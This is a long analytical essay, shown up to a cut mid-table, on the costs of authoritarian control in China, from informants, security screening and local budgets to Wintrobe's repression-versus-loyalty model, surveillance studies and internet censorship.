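China manages with so few security staff because it spreads the work among other organisations. Universities watch students, state companies watch employees and neighbourhood committees watch residents. The party operates in all of these places and can make life easier or harder for the people in them, so most informants work without pay. The political-legal commissions coordinate the effort, starting with a national conference each January, and local officials increase surveillance around sensitive dates such as the annual session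 of parliament.

If 12 million informants each gave an hour a week, they would work about 620 million hours a year, as much as more than 300,000 full-time employees. None of this work appears in the security budget. The hour a week is a guess, and the true average could be much lower. Pei's estimate, like the Stasi's registers, doesn't separate idle informants from busy ones.

Pei argues that labour and organisation, rather than facial recognition and big data, are the backbone of the system. Cameras mainly cover public places, and a person can wear a mask or leave his phone at home. Somebody still has to visit a known petitioner's home to check that he has not taken the train to Beijing. Pei accepts that technology has greatly increased the party's capacity, and he stresses that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part works because the technical details are secret. His evidence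 shows that the system uses a lot of labour, but not how much labour the machines have already replaced.

China can afford the labour of surveillance because the authorities concentrate it on a small share of the population. Pei estimates that two mass watch lists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. On a sensitive date, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Doing that for ten million people at once would require 50 million watchers, 25 times the number of uniformed police.

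Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if economic stagnation drove another 1% of the population into protest or other hostile activity. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, but the mechanism is plausible. The cost of watching one more person stays low while there are spare officials and informants, then climbs steeply when they run out. A slump would increase the number of people to watch while reducing revenue. Pei doesn't expect this alone to bring the party down, since it can always turn to harsher methods.

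### The business of security checks

An industry has also grown up around public security. Sinopsis' *Security Gates of China* examines one branch, the bag scanners and metal detectors at the entrances to metro stations, airports, hospitals and courts. By its estimates, about 90 million people a day pass through security checks on public transport alone. The industry takes in some 120 billion yuan a year and keeps 1.1 to 1.3 million screeners on duty.

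Sinopsis divides the money into 94 billion yuan for labour services, 19.5 billion for equipment and 6.5 billion for business abroad. Labour makes up more than four-fifths of the domestic spending, which is consistent with Pei's view of the wider system. The domestic total comes to about 3.5 yuan per passenger check. The real unit cost must be lower, because the count of 90 million passengers a day leaves out people checked at hospitals and courts.

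No single budget heading covers this spending. In Shanghai the metro company pays for its own screening, while in Shenzhen the police pay, with a subsidy of perhaps 1.2 to 2.5 billion yuan a year that first appeared in an audit in 2024. Cities such as Fuzhou and Qingdao pay directly from their budgets. Courts use their funds for judicial police, and hospitals include the gates in a larger "safe hospital" programme. Sinopsis believes that the state deliberately scattered the costs to hide them, but they could also be scattered because each institution pays for screening at its own entrances. The total equals nearly 8% of the national security budget, and much of it lies outside that budget.

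The checks have a real safety purpose, so it would be wrong to count all 120 billion yuan as political control. But Sinopsis shows why such spending can grow without any new threat to the regime. Equipment makers get orders, security firms get contracts, and local officials can point to jobs and a year without a major incident. After a doctor was killed in a hospital in Wenzhou in July 2024, hospitals across the country rushed to install scanners. The aviation authority issued six new screening standards the same year, which create demand for new machines.

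Chinese lenders and aid agencies have also opened a market abroad. The research group AidData counted 210 grants and loans that supplied scanners to 65 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2022, according to Sinopsis. Selling control equipment abroad lets a state recover part of the cost of developing it.

Screeners are poorly paid, typically earning about 4,500 yuan a month, and 60 to 80% of them leave within a year. Screeners are also becoming easier to replace. The Guangzhou metro once employed more than 2,400 people to look at X-ray images and now employs fewer than 70. If other operators do the same, each check will cost much less, and checks will be much less useful to local officials as a source of jobs.

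### Strain on local governments

Local governments paid less than 80% of China's internal-security costs before 2000, 83% in 2012 and 86% in 2022. They took on this larger share just before one of their main sources of income shrank. Land in Chinese cities belongs to the state, and local governments sell developers the right to use it. According to CEIC, income from these sales fell by a third, from a peak of 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 5.8 trillion in 2023. This income goes into a separate budget, called government-managed funds, whose revenue fell 7% in 2025. The Ministry of Finance attributes most of that fall to a further decline in land sales.

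Transfers from Beijing ease the pressure on local budgets. In 2025 local governments collected 12.2 trillion yuan in general revenue and received another 10.2 trillion from the central government. But the central government's own revenue fell by 6.5% that year. MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, calculates that the national deficit has grown by an average of 14% a year since 2019 and that interest payments have risen by more than half. Under the 2025 plan, interest on government debt was to cost 1.39 trillion yuan, almost as much as internal security.

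Security spending strains some local governments more than national averages show. Shenzhen can pay its police and buy them new equipment, while a poor county with empty building plots may have to choose between the two. Local police have to solve burglaries as well as watch petitioners, and analysts in China and abroad have described stations that lack the resources for both. If a county keeps up its political policing by neglecting ordinary crime, its residents are less safe. Pei expects poor counties to have trouble maintaining the surveillance equipment they bought in better years.

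The strain on their budgets makes local governments less likely to be able to repeat the spending growth of the 2010s, but it doesn't mean that they are about to run out of police. The party can protect police funding by cutting something else, and it can move money from rich provinces to poor ones.

### Police who raise their own money

Some local authorities that are short of revenue use law enforcement to raise money. Their police impose inflated fines or seize property on thin legal grounds. Some target companies in richer provinces, a practice known in China as "deep-sea fishing". In spring 2025 the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the country's highest prosecuting body, launched a campaign against profit-seeking enforcement and illegal policing across jurisdictions.

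*Cash-Strapped Chinese Cities Turn to Fines for Revenue, Study Shows* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the magazine Caixin, describes research that suggests the use of fines to raise revenue goes beyond a few scandals. Economists at Renmin University studied 279 cities between 2015 and 2023. They found that fines and confiscations averaged 14.7% of the cities' non-tax revenue and became more important over the period. They also found that such enforcement deterred new businesses in vulnerable sectors.

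The figure doesn't measure political repression, because traffic police, market inspectors and environmental officials also impose fines, and some of the people they fine have broken the law. A local slump could also produce part of the pattern, because it both leaves a city short of money and discourages new firms.

Even so, the fines have a hidden cost, like the Russian seizures. The police bureau gains the money, but the government as a whole loses tax revenue from companies that never open. Beijing wants private firms to invest, but its police scare them off. This is an agency cost, like that of the overly powerful generals of the late Qing. To limit it, Beijing has to pay prosecutors to watch the police.

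### Xinjiang and the price of near-total control

The party has come closest to attempting total control in Xinjiang, in China's far west, where many people are Uyghurs or belong to other mostly Muslim groups. From 2017 the authorities interned a million or more of them, by many estimates, and filled the towns with police posts, cameras and checkpoints. Regional budget reports show that security spending nearly doubled in 2017, from about 30 billion to about 58 billion yuan, or around 2,400 yuan for each of the region's roughly 24 million inhabitants.

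In 2012 Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, the most politically sensitive parts of China, spent 2.8 times as much per person on security as the average for the rest of the country. By 2022 they spent more than three times as much, a difference of about 1,840 yuan per person each year.

Xinjiang could not easily have paid for this security spending from its own revenue. Spending at the 2017 level of 58 billion yuan would have taken 39% of the region's 2020 revenue, which was 147.7 billion yuan according to the regional finance department (新疆维吾尔自治区财政厅) in its budget report, *关于2025年自治区预算执行情况和2026年自治区预算草案的报告* (2026). But transfers from Beijing pay for most of what the Xinjiang government spends, so the region's security spending depends on the finances of the whole country. Xinjiang's own revenue has also grown, reaching 266.3 billion yuan in 2025, of which 58 billion would be 22%.

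Security takes a larger share of output in Tibet and Xinjiang than in Shanghai and Guangdong, which have far more companies, universities, specialised trades and foreign visitors. This counts against the argument that complexity makes control expensive, since that would make Shanghai and Guangdong the costliest to control relative to their output. The party's aims in Tibet and Xinjiang, and the resistance it expects there, explain the cost better than the complexity of the local economies does.

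The 2022 figures imply that the three sensitive regions spent about 2,700 yuan per person on security. Extending such control to all 1.4 billion people in China at that rate would cost roughly 3.8 trillion yuan, or nearly 15% of all government spending that year instead of 5.5%. Spending that much is possible, since China plans to spend more than that on education.

The real cost would be higher, however, because the budget omits the work that officials in Xinjiang did outside the security services and the output lost while people were held in camps. A nationwide system would also have no richer provinces to subsidise it. And the spending did not silence all dissent, since the protests that spread across China in late 2022 began after a deadly fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang.

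## When do rulers buy loyalty instead of repressing?

A security budget shows only part of what a ruler pays to stay in power. East Germany also spent heavily on cheap rents, childcare and pensions, which strained its finances more than the Stasi did. Political scientists call it *co-optation* when a ruler wins support with money, jobs, policy or status instead of force. If rulers can substitute force for co-optation and vice versa, cheaper policing could change how much they spend on welfare as well as on police.

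The economist Ronald Wintrobe presented the best-known model of this choice in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) and developed it in a 1998 book. In his model, a ruler uses repression and loyalty to produce power, and each has a price.

### The prices of repression and loyalty

A ruler who represses mostly pays the wages of the people who make arrests and guard prisoners, while one who buys loyalty has to give supporters enough to keep them better off with him than without him. In a review of Wintrobe's book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, the economist Bryan Caplan (1999) explains that dictators buy loyalty as firms do, by paying people more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose the manager of a state factory earns 1,500 a month and could earn 1,000 in any other job. The extra 500 is the price of his loyalty, and he loses it if he turns against the ruler. The threat of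 losing it works especially well in a dictatorship, where the government controls most of the other jobs too.

Rulers often pay for loyalty and repression out of the same revenue. Capéau and Verwimp modelled a country that depends on a single export crop, where the ruler sets the price that farmers receive. If the crop sells abroad for 10 and farmers get 6, the ruler has 4 left for his police. Raising the farmers' price to 7 wins him support but leaves only 3 for the police.

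Repression can become more expensive because the soldiers who carry it out demand more pay. In *The Logic of the North Korean Dictatorship* (2011), Wintrobe argues that military regimes can at first repress more cheaply than civilian ones. But generals in power raise military pay, and soldiers who were left out demand raises too, so the regime loses its advantage. Many Latin American juntas of the 1970s handed power back to civilians in return for protected military budgets and a promise not to prosecute them. The unit cost of control rose in these regimes because soldiers had bargaining power, which had little to do with the complexity of society.

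Rulers can't rely on repression alone, because it hides information they need. Frightened people pretend to support the regime, so a ruler doesn't know how much support he has. Wintrobe calls this the dictator's dilemma, and in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (2001) he says it is why successful dictators also buy the loyalty of at least some groups. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) model this dilemma formally in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*. In their model, a very repressive ruler can send out his forces against a threat that may not exist, or hold them back and risk a revolt. Elections with limited competition can help him by revealing some of the discontent.

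A person who joins a revolt bears the whole risk of doing so but hardly changes its chances of success, as Wintrobe points out in his book chapter *A more general model* (1998). Most people therefore stay at home even if they hate the regime, which gives rulers a large advantage.

Caplan objects that the same logic makes it hard to buy a whole population's loyalty. A citizen can drive over a new bridge whether or not he supports the leader who built it, so a purely self-interested citizen has no reason to give anything in return. Popular leaders still build bridges, and Caplan explains this by arguing that people take sides mainly to express their beliefs. If he is right, the amount a ruler must spend to win loyalty depends heavily on nationalism and ideology, and a budget is a poor guide to it.

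### Tinpots and totalitarians

Wintrobe's "tinpot" dictator wants to stay in office as cheaply as possible and spend the remaining money on palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts. *The tinpot and the totalitarian* (1998), a book chapter, gives the examples of Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua, the Shah of Iran, Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines and Manuel Noriega of Panama. Wintrobe's "totalitarian" dictator wants as much power over the population as he can get. These are extreme cases, and in the fuller model a ruler can care about both power and personal consumption.

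Tinpot and totalitarian rulers respond very differently when control becomes cheaper. A tinpot needs only a certain amount of power, so he keeps the money he saves. A totalitarian prefers more control to anything else he could buy, so he spends the savings on more informants, propaganda or privileges for party members, limited only by his means.

This is an extreme rebound effect. Under a totalitarian, the burden of control can stay high however far the unit cost falls.

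### What happens when repression gets cheaper

A small example shows how much a ruler might save. The formula and all the numbers in it are illustrative:

**Power = √(repression × loyalty)**

Suppose a unit of repression and a unit of loyalty each cost 1, and a tinpot needs 100 units of power. His cheapest choice is 100 units of each, for a total of 200. If a new technology halves the price of repression, the same mix costs him 50 for repression and 100 for loyalty, or 150. He can spend even less by buying more repression and less loyalty. About 141 units of repression and 71 of loyalty still give him 100 units of power, and he spends about 71 on each, or about 141 in total.

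When the price of repression halves, the ruler's total cost falls by only about 29%, because he still has to buy loyalty at the old price. Each further halving cuts the remaining cost by another 29%. After four halvings, the price of repression is down by 94% and the total cost by 75%.

A totalitarian with the same budget of 200 would still spend all of it. At the new price he can buy 200 units of repression and 100 of loyalty, which raises his power from 100 to 141. His subjects face twice as much repression, though his budget is unchanged.

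Because of the square root, a ruler with no loyalty has no power, however many policemen he employs. When repression gets cheaper, a ruler saves more if it can easily replace loyalty. The table shows what happens to a ruler who still wants 100 units of power after the price of repression halves. For close substitutes, it uses power = (½ × repression^0.8 + ½ × loyalty^0.8)^1.25, and for perfect substitutes, power is the average of repression and loyalty.

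| Case | Spent on repression | Spent on loyalty | Total | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price change | 100 | 100 | 200 | |
| Square-root formula | 71 | 71 | 141 | 29% |
| Close substitutes | 110 | 7 | 117 | 41% |
| Perfect substitutes | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |

When repression and buying loyalty are close substitutes, spending on repression rises by 10% while the total cost of staying in power falls by 41%. Security budgets such as China's or Russia's, even when complete, can therefore make control look more expensive when it is getting cheaper, because they leave out what the ruler saves on loyalty.

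How well repression and buying loyalty can substitute for each other probably depends on whom the ruler is dealing with. He can arrest a pamphleteer instead of bribing him, but he still needs the loyalty of the officers who carry out the arrests.

### How the economy affects repression

Wintrobe's most surprising prediction is that in an economic slump a tinpot represses more and a totalitarian represses less. Loyalty falls when the economy does badly, and a ruler can't quickly rebuild it, but he can change the level of repression at once. In the square-root example, if loyalty drops from 100 to 80, the tinpot needs 125 units of repression to keep his 100 units of power. But at the original 100 units of repression, the next unit now adds only about 0.45 of a unit of power instead of 0.5, which gives a totalitarian a reason to cut back. Growth has the opposite effect, making a totalitarian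 more repressive.

Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed* (1999), a review by the economic historian Peter Howlett, recounts how Wintrobe applied this to Iran. The Shah relaxed repression as the economy worsened, when a tinpot dictator should have increased it. Wintrobe considers this the classic mistake of such rulers.

The historical evidence for the prediction is weak. Wintrobe wrote that almost two decades of growth had brought no relaxation of repression in China. Caplan replied that this overlooked how sharply Mao's successors had curtailed the terror of the Cultural Revolution. He also thought Wintrobe's account of the Soviet Union confused how rich the country was with how fast it was growing. A ruler's type is also hard to establish independently. If historians call a ruler totalitarian because he tightened control in good years, that tightening can't also confirm the theory.

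### Ruling by manipulating beliefs

A ruler can also make people loyal without paying them, by persuading them that he governs well. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many recent dictators rule this way. An informational autocrat uses propaganda to convince the public that he is competent, and he censors or co-opts better-informed people who know otherwise. Twentieth-century dictators mostly relied on fear, and many killed or imprisoned thousands.

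Using several sources, including their own new dataset on how autocrats keep control, Guriev and Treisman found that political violence has declined and that rulers increasingly try to hide the repression they still use. Rulers have also dropped official ideologies, imitated democratic institutions and used their speeches to talk about their performance instead of making threats. Earlier dictators might have filled prisons with political opponents, but an informational autocrat is more likely to harass them, charge them with invented non-political crimes or push them to emigrate.

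The decline in recorded violence may overstate the real decline. A list of political prisoners may leave out a critic jailed for tax fraud, and the theory predicts that rulers will use such charges more often. Killing may also have fallen for reasons outside the theory. When the Cold War ended, several civil wars ended too, and some brutal regimes lost their foreign backers.

Mass repression still happens, as in the camps in Xinjiang and the shootings in Iran. Guriev and Treisman allow that informational autocrats may use considerable violence against ethnic insurgents, but Iran shows that a government can also use it against the general population when persuasion fails. A trend across many rulers also counts a small state as much as China, so the typical dictator could become less violent with little change for most people living under dictatorship.

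In Wintrobe's terms, propaganda lowers the price of loyalty. Under the square-root formula, halving either that price or the price of repression would save 29%, and halving both would save 50%. But the informed elite is the expensive part of the audience, because the ruler has to silence or pay its members. Education and a modern economy enlarge this group, so informational autocracy may become more expensive as a society grows more complex, which would bring back Dahl's problem in a new form.

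### Digital surveillance in Chinese counties

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020) examines what happens when a government gets better at identifying its opponents. It distinguishes radicals, who would organise a protest, from moderates, who might join one. Both hide their views, so the police can't tell them apart. Arresting people at random damages the economy and provokes a backlash. Paying off the radicals is expensive, and they may take the money and protest later. A government that lacks information therefore offers something to everyone, such as better pensions or clinics. This doesn't win over the radicals, but it keeps many moderates at home, and a protest needs both groups to succeed.

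Once surveillance reveals who the radicals are, arresting them becomes cheaper than buying loyalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better pensions would keep a town quiet for 10 million a year. Arrests cost 3 million, but if the police miss the organisers, the unrest costs another 20 million. With a 50% chance of finding them, repression costs 13 million on average, so pensions are cheaper. With an 80% chance, repression costs 7 million on average, so arrests are cheaper. The two options cost the same when the chance is 65%.

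Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase combined population databases, internet monitoring tools, and identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop him.

About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had completed the first phase by 2005, and about 280 others finished later. Xu compared how spending changed in the counties of the two groups. If spending had followed similar trends in both groups before 2005, the system probably caused any gap that opened afterwards. He found that counties with a completed system spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts. Another method, which adjusts for each county's spending in the previous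 year, gave 3.6%. Xu treats these figures as the upper and lower bounds of the effect.

Xu measured actual repression using a list of political prisoners compiled for a commission of the US Congress, with 4,531 usable entries from 2006 to 2017. The project's second phase put street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Afterwards, these places averaged about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others. That is a large increase compared with the average of 0.13 across all counties, and it remained when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2017 the gap had closed. The police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or people may have learned to hide, but Xu's data cannot show which.

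Counties with a completed first-phase camera system spent about 29 million yuan a year more on security than other counties, but less on co-optation, with 31 million less for welfare and 10 million less for agriculture. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly. They also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and about 5% lower grain output than Xu's comparison would predict. The grain figure is weaker evidence, because places that get street cameras may also be losing farmland to new housing.

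### Did surveillance make control cheaper?

Xu calculates that the reduction in co-optation was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending. This looks like the close-substitutes row of the table, in which the police budget rises and the total falls. The net saving would be about 16 million yuan per county each year.

But that saving is very uncertain. It includes 4 million yuan from education, an effect Xu could not distinguish statistically from zero. The estimate for welfare alone could be off by more than 20 million yuan in either direction, which is enough to wipe out the saving. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the first systems were complete.

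The county budgets also leave out most of the cost of the surveillance system, because the central government paid for it. If the Golden Shield cost more than 16 million yuan per county each year, the state as a whole saved nothing, even by Xu's estimate. His comparison also holds each county's total spending constant, so it shows how counties divided their money, not whether they spent less. Xu suggests that officials could put their welfare savings toward other things that helped their careers, such as large development projects. A county official who does this resembles a tinpot, because he buys enough calm to keep his job and spends the rest on his own goals.

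Xu's study gives fairly good evidence that better information shifts spending from buying loyalty to targeted repression, but little evidence about the total cost of control. Modern AI could strengthen this shift by identifying opponents more accurately, but the study covered databases, card scanners and early camera networks, so its data can't show by how much.

China's later budgets provide a rough check on whether spending shifted from welfare to policing nationwide. Security's share of government spending barely changed after 2012, even as camera systems spread across the country. A large shift should have raised that share, unless cheaper equipment or unpaid informants kept it down. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) models a contest in which technology helps both protesters and a government that represses them in advance, and finds that the technology may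 strengthen the government's control. This is consistent with Xu's result but does not test it.

Better information can also make loyalty cheaper to enforce. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed them to officials in a simple computer program. Xu cites research finding that these voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Officials with such a list can reserve jobs for supporters and avoid spending money on people who would vote against the government anyway.

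## Why do censors settle for partial control?

Internet censorship in China is fairly easy to get around. A student in Beijing can read blocked sites by installing a VPN (virtual private network), a program that sends his traffic through a computer abroad. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that these gaps serve the government better than a perfect barrier would. She describes censorship as a tax on information because getting around it takes time, money and effort, and most people won't go to even a little trouble to read about politics.

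### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts distinguishes three instruments of censorship. *Fear* is the threat of punishment for spreading or reading forbidden information. *Friction* makes the information slower or more awkward to reach, for example when censors block a foreign website, delete posts or reorder search results. *Flooding* buries the information under other material.

| Instrument | What the censor pays for | Cost of covering one more person | Whom it misses |
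|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Police, courts, informants | High | People who don't know the rules, or accept the risk |
| Friction | Filters, blocks, deletions | Very low | People who badly want the information |
| Flooding | Writing and posting | Very low | People who already know what to look for |

Fear is hard to apply to a whole population. In the interview *Molly Roberts on Censored* (Chen, 2020), Roberts explains that a threat can deter people only if they know what is forbidden and what will happen to them. Now that almost anyone can publish, nearly the whole population needs to know this. Threats also make people angry and worsen the dictator's dilemma, because frightened people hide their grievances. Friction causes less trouble because a user whose page loads slowly can't tell whether to blame a censor or a bad connection.

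Suppose 1,000 people would read a banned article if it were one click away. If reaching it takes ten minutes, 900 of them give up, and if it takes two hours, another 90 do. The last ten will keep trying unless the police stop them. In this invented example, one filter is enough to deter the 900, but an officer has to deal with each of the last ten individually, which is why a complete ban costs so much more than a partial one.

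A complete ban also costs revenue. North Korea keeps out far more information than China does, but as Roberts points out, it has few economic ties with the outside world to lose.

Roberts and William Hobbs estimated that, before China blocked Instagram in 2014, about 160,000 people a day posted on Twitter from mainland China, where it was already blocked. That was 0.026% of the mainland's internet users, compared with about 1.7% in Hong Kong, where Twitter was freely available. Friction may not explain the whole 65-fold gap, since Hong Kong is richer and has closer ties abroad, but the gap is hard to explain without it.

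The people who got through tended to live in cities, know foreign languages and take an interest in politics. Friction therefore misses many of the educated, well-connected people whom Dahl expected to organise an opposition. The Chinese government directs fear mainly at such people, especially journalists and prominent social media users. This selective repression needs far fewer police than frightening everyone would.

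### Which posts disappear

To study what Chinese censors delete, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts collected social media posts before the censors reached them and later checked which ones were gone. In a follow-up experiment they submitted posts of their own. Censors left a good deal of criticism alone but removed posts that might bring people together, whether or not the posts opposed the government. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* (2013) reports King's conclusion that the government fears social media's ability to move people much more than it fears criticism. Some scholars argue instead that censors mainly suppress news that threatens the party's legitimacy.

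Selective deletion still takes a lot of work, because people or software must check a thousand posts to find the one that calls for a march. The government passes much of this expense to social media companies, which hire the censors and risk fines if they miss something.

### The price of a flood

The same three researchers measured flooding in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. The government was rumoured to employ as many as two million people to argue its case online under false names. The researchers obtained leaked emails between local offices and the propaganda department of one county in southeastern China. According to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*, these contained nearly 44,000 fabricated posts from 2013 and 2014. The researchers scaled this up to an estimate of 448 million posts a year nationwide,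 which could be well off because it extrapolates from a single county.

The posts mostly praised China or the party's revolutionary history and avoided arguments. They came in bursts. *Chinese government wields fake social media posts against collective action, study finds* (Powell, 2016) describes these bursts as an attempt to look like viral outbursts. Most of the writers were government employees, and the researchers found no evidence that the writers were paid extra.

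Flooding would be cheap even if the government paid the people who write the posts. At two minutes a post, 448 million posts take about 15 million hours, or a year's work for some 7,500 full-time employees. At the 4,500 yuan a month that a metro bag screener earns, they would cost about 400 million yuan a year, less than 0.03% of China's planned internal-security spending in 2025.

A language model could write the posts for much less. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* (2026) gives prices of $4.40 for Chinese models and $25 for American ones, presumably per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At 100 tokens a post, 448 million posts would cost about $200,000 with the Chinese models and $1.1 million with the American ones, excluding the work of running the accounts and choosing when to post. But the saving can hardly affect the burden of control, because paying people to write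 the posts already cost so little.

AI may do more to improve the quality of propaganda. Lee (2025) writes that poor human-written content had largely limited pro-China disinformation campaigns. But such campaigns still need people. In February 2026 OpenAI blocked a Chinese user who had tried to use ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. According to The Insider, the network behind the campaign involved hundreds of employees as well as several AI models and thousands of bots.

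### Free access for students in Beijing

If friction is what keeps people from reading forbidden news, they should read it once the friction is removed. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this on students at two Beijing universities. Of the 1,807 they recruited, 331 already used a tool to evade censorship. These students came from richer and politically better-connected families than the others.

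The economists randomly divided the remaining 1,476 students into three groups. One group of 650 received a free 18-month subscription to a fast, reliable evasion tool, worth $25 a month, and four months of encouragement to read foreign news. Another 313 received only the subscription. The control group of 513 received no tool, though 328 of them received the same encouragement. The encouragement consisted of newsletters about foreign news sites for the first two months and quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer for the next two. The answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

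Only 53% of the students who received the subscription alone activated it. Of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time, 86% activated that account within a week, so students had probably seen the subscription offer. Among those who used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang think the students underestimated the value of news they had never read. Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason. The students knew the tool logged their browsing, and 77% of the men and 62% of the women still used it to look at pornography at least once, though a student might reasonably worry more about the political police than about embarrassment.

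The newsletters alone had little effect on the encouraged students, but during the paid quizzes they spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. Most of the increase lasted after the payments stopped, and at the end of the trial about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that their trust in the government was 21.3% lower than that of unexposed students, and that they were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad but no more likely to plan to protest.

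News also spread to roommates, but weakly. When a student who browsed foreign sites knew about a censored event, the roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know too. Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model of the student population, in which the censorship system survived when many more students got free access, but news reached everyone when all of them got both access and encouragement. The model assumes that the government doesn't react, which it surely would, and students at elite universities are hardly typical of China. Still, the trial suggests that much censored news goes unread because people are indifferent to it, which costs the government nothing, and that the censorship system depends on their remaining indifferent.

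### Automated censors and chatbots

Chinese users have long used puns to evade word filters. When a filter blocked *hexie* ("harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship), they wrote a near-identical word meaning "river crab", and companies had to employ thousands of moderators who understood the puns. The Insider says that AI can now recognise sarcasm, puns and upside-down text in images, and that companies no longer need large teams of moderators. It gives no staff numbers or budgets to support this. If it is right, the savings would go first to the companies that employed the moderators.

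A chatbot can combine friction with flooding. The Insider describes Chinese models that avoid questions about human rights in Xinjiang or the status of Taiwan and offer favourable accounts of China's economy. A user who gets a fluent answer may not notice what is missing. Training and testing a model to behave this way is a fixed cost, but an evasive answer costs no more to produce than an honest one. Customers may even pay to use the model. On OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai increased their combined share of tokens from 4% in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026, helped by low prices. These figures don't show whether the answers change anyone's opinions.

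### Why a ruler might want some criticism

Total censorship would also deprive a ruler of useful information. Beijing can't easily see whether a distant county chief is stealing, but the people who live there can. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, built a model in which the central government lets journalists expose local officials but limits the number of bad reports:

**Reported discontent = the smaller of actual discontent and the ceiling**

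Suppose censors allow reports of discontent in at most 10% of communities. In a good year, 6% are discontented, journalists report on all of them, and Beijing punishes the officials responsible. In a bad year, 30% are discontented, but journalists can report on only 10%. People in a discontented town can't tell whether 10% of communities are discontented or 30%, so they hesitate to revolt. The drawback for the government is that it doesn't know the true level either, and two-thirds of the discontented communities go unreported.

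Local television carries some of this limited criticism. *Legitimacy on Air*, an essay on Chinese news programmes, describes reports on delayed services, poor infrastructure and inefficient offices that make the state look responsive. The reports also give the central government a cheap check on local officials, because the broadcaster does the investigating. But provincial propaganda departments have their own reasons to hide bad local news that could hurt officials' careers, so Beijing has to stop them from censoring too much.

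Lorentzen's model does not imply that this tolerance will last. If people also learn about discontent from the internet, the government may have to restrict the press further. It would also have less reason to tolerate journalists at all if it had other ways to catch corrupt officials, and AI could provide one.

### Does the cost of total control ever fall due?

Partial control weakens the argument that rising costs must eventually bring down a dictatorship. In the earlier example of an imaginary state, the burden of control rose from 5% to about 18% of revenue in twenty years. If the state only has to stop calls to gather, and these grow no faster than revenue, the burden stays at 5%. But finding those calls still requires some screening of everything else, so this result depends on the screening being very cheap.

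China's government evidently tolerates a good deal of unrest. PRIO cites the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has tightened. People still protest about unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution. This would be a failure for a regime that wanted total control, but one that only wants to stay in power can accept hundreds of separate wage protests as long as they don't join up.

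### When everyone climbs the wall at once

Friction works only while most people don't care enough to overcome it. Roberts says it tends to fail when censors take away popular entertainment and in a crisis, when people look harder for information that affects their safety. For example, more people in China evaded censorship when COVID-19 broke out.

The blocking of Instagram shows how quickly this can happen. Protests began in Hong Kong on 26 September 2014, and three days later China blocked the site, apparently to keep out pictures of the police using tear gas. Hobbs and Roberts tracked posts that carried a location in mainland China. The daily number of Instagram users in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, which means 53% evaded the block. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download chart in a day. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimate that 8 to 16 million people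 bypassed the block to keep using Instagram.

People who had only wanted their photographs back now had a tool that gave them access to the rest of the internet, which Hobbs and Roberts call a gateway effect. New Twitter sign-ups from China rose to about six times their usual level, with no similar jump in Hong Kong. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but within days some were discussing the protests. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

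The effect partly lasted. Among users who had joined Twitter that week, about three times as many discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo when he died in 2017 as normal sign-up rates would have predicted. On average, though, users from that week were less political than other newcomers.

The government can reduce such effects by moving slowly. It slowed Google for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave users time to drift to Chinese alternatives. In the months after the Instagram block, VPNs became harder to use. The government can also tighten control for short periods. Chen and Yang note that it cuts off some cheaper VPNs during the annual session of parliament and presumably spares others because businesses need them.

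A regime may be able to afford short periods of near-total control even if it can't afford permanent total control. If near-total control costs ten times as much as partial control but the regime needs it for only two weeks a year, its yearly spending on control rises by about 35%. Money may matter less than speed, because a government can't train thousands of censors overnight. Automated filters could expand faster if the computers were available, though they might not detect a new form of protest. In 2022 the anti-lockdown movement grew for months despite heavy censorship, and by the end protesters were holding up blank sheets of paper.

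## Does blocking the internet grow costlier as people evade it?

The extra effort of getting around the blocks keeps most people in China away from blocked sites, but some always get through, and their number can jump in a crisis. Governments respond by improving their filters, and programmers then update the tools people use to evade them. If each round costs the censor more than the last, internet censorship would be a good example of control that eventually becomes unaffordable.

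### How a national filter works

Most of a country's internet traffic passes through the networks of a limited number of telecom companies. A government can put filtering equipment there instead of on every phone. It has four main methods:

| What the censor does | How people get around it | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the addresses of forbidden sites | They connect through a computer with another address | Harmless sites at the same address |
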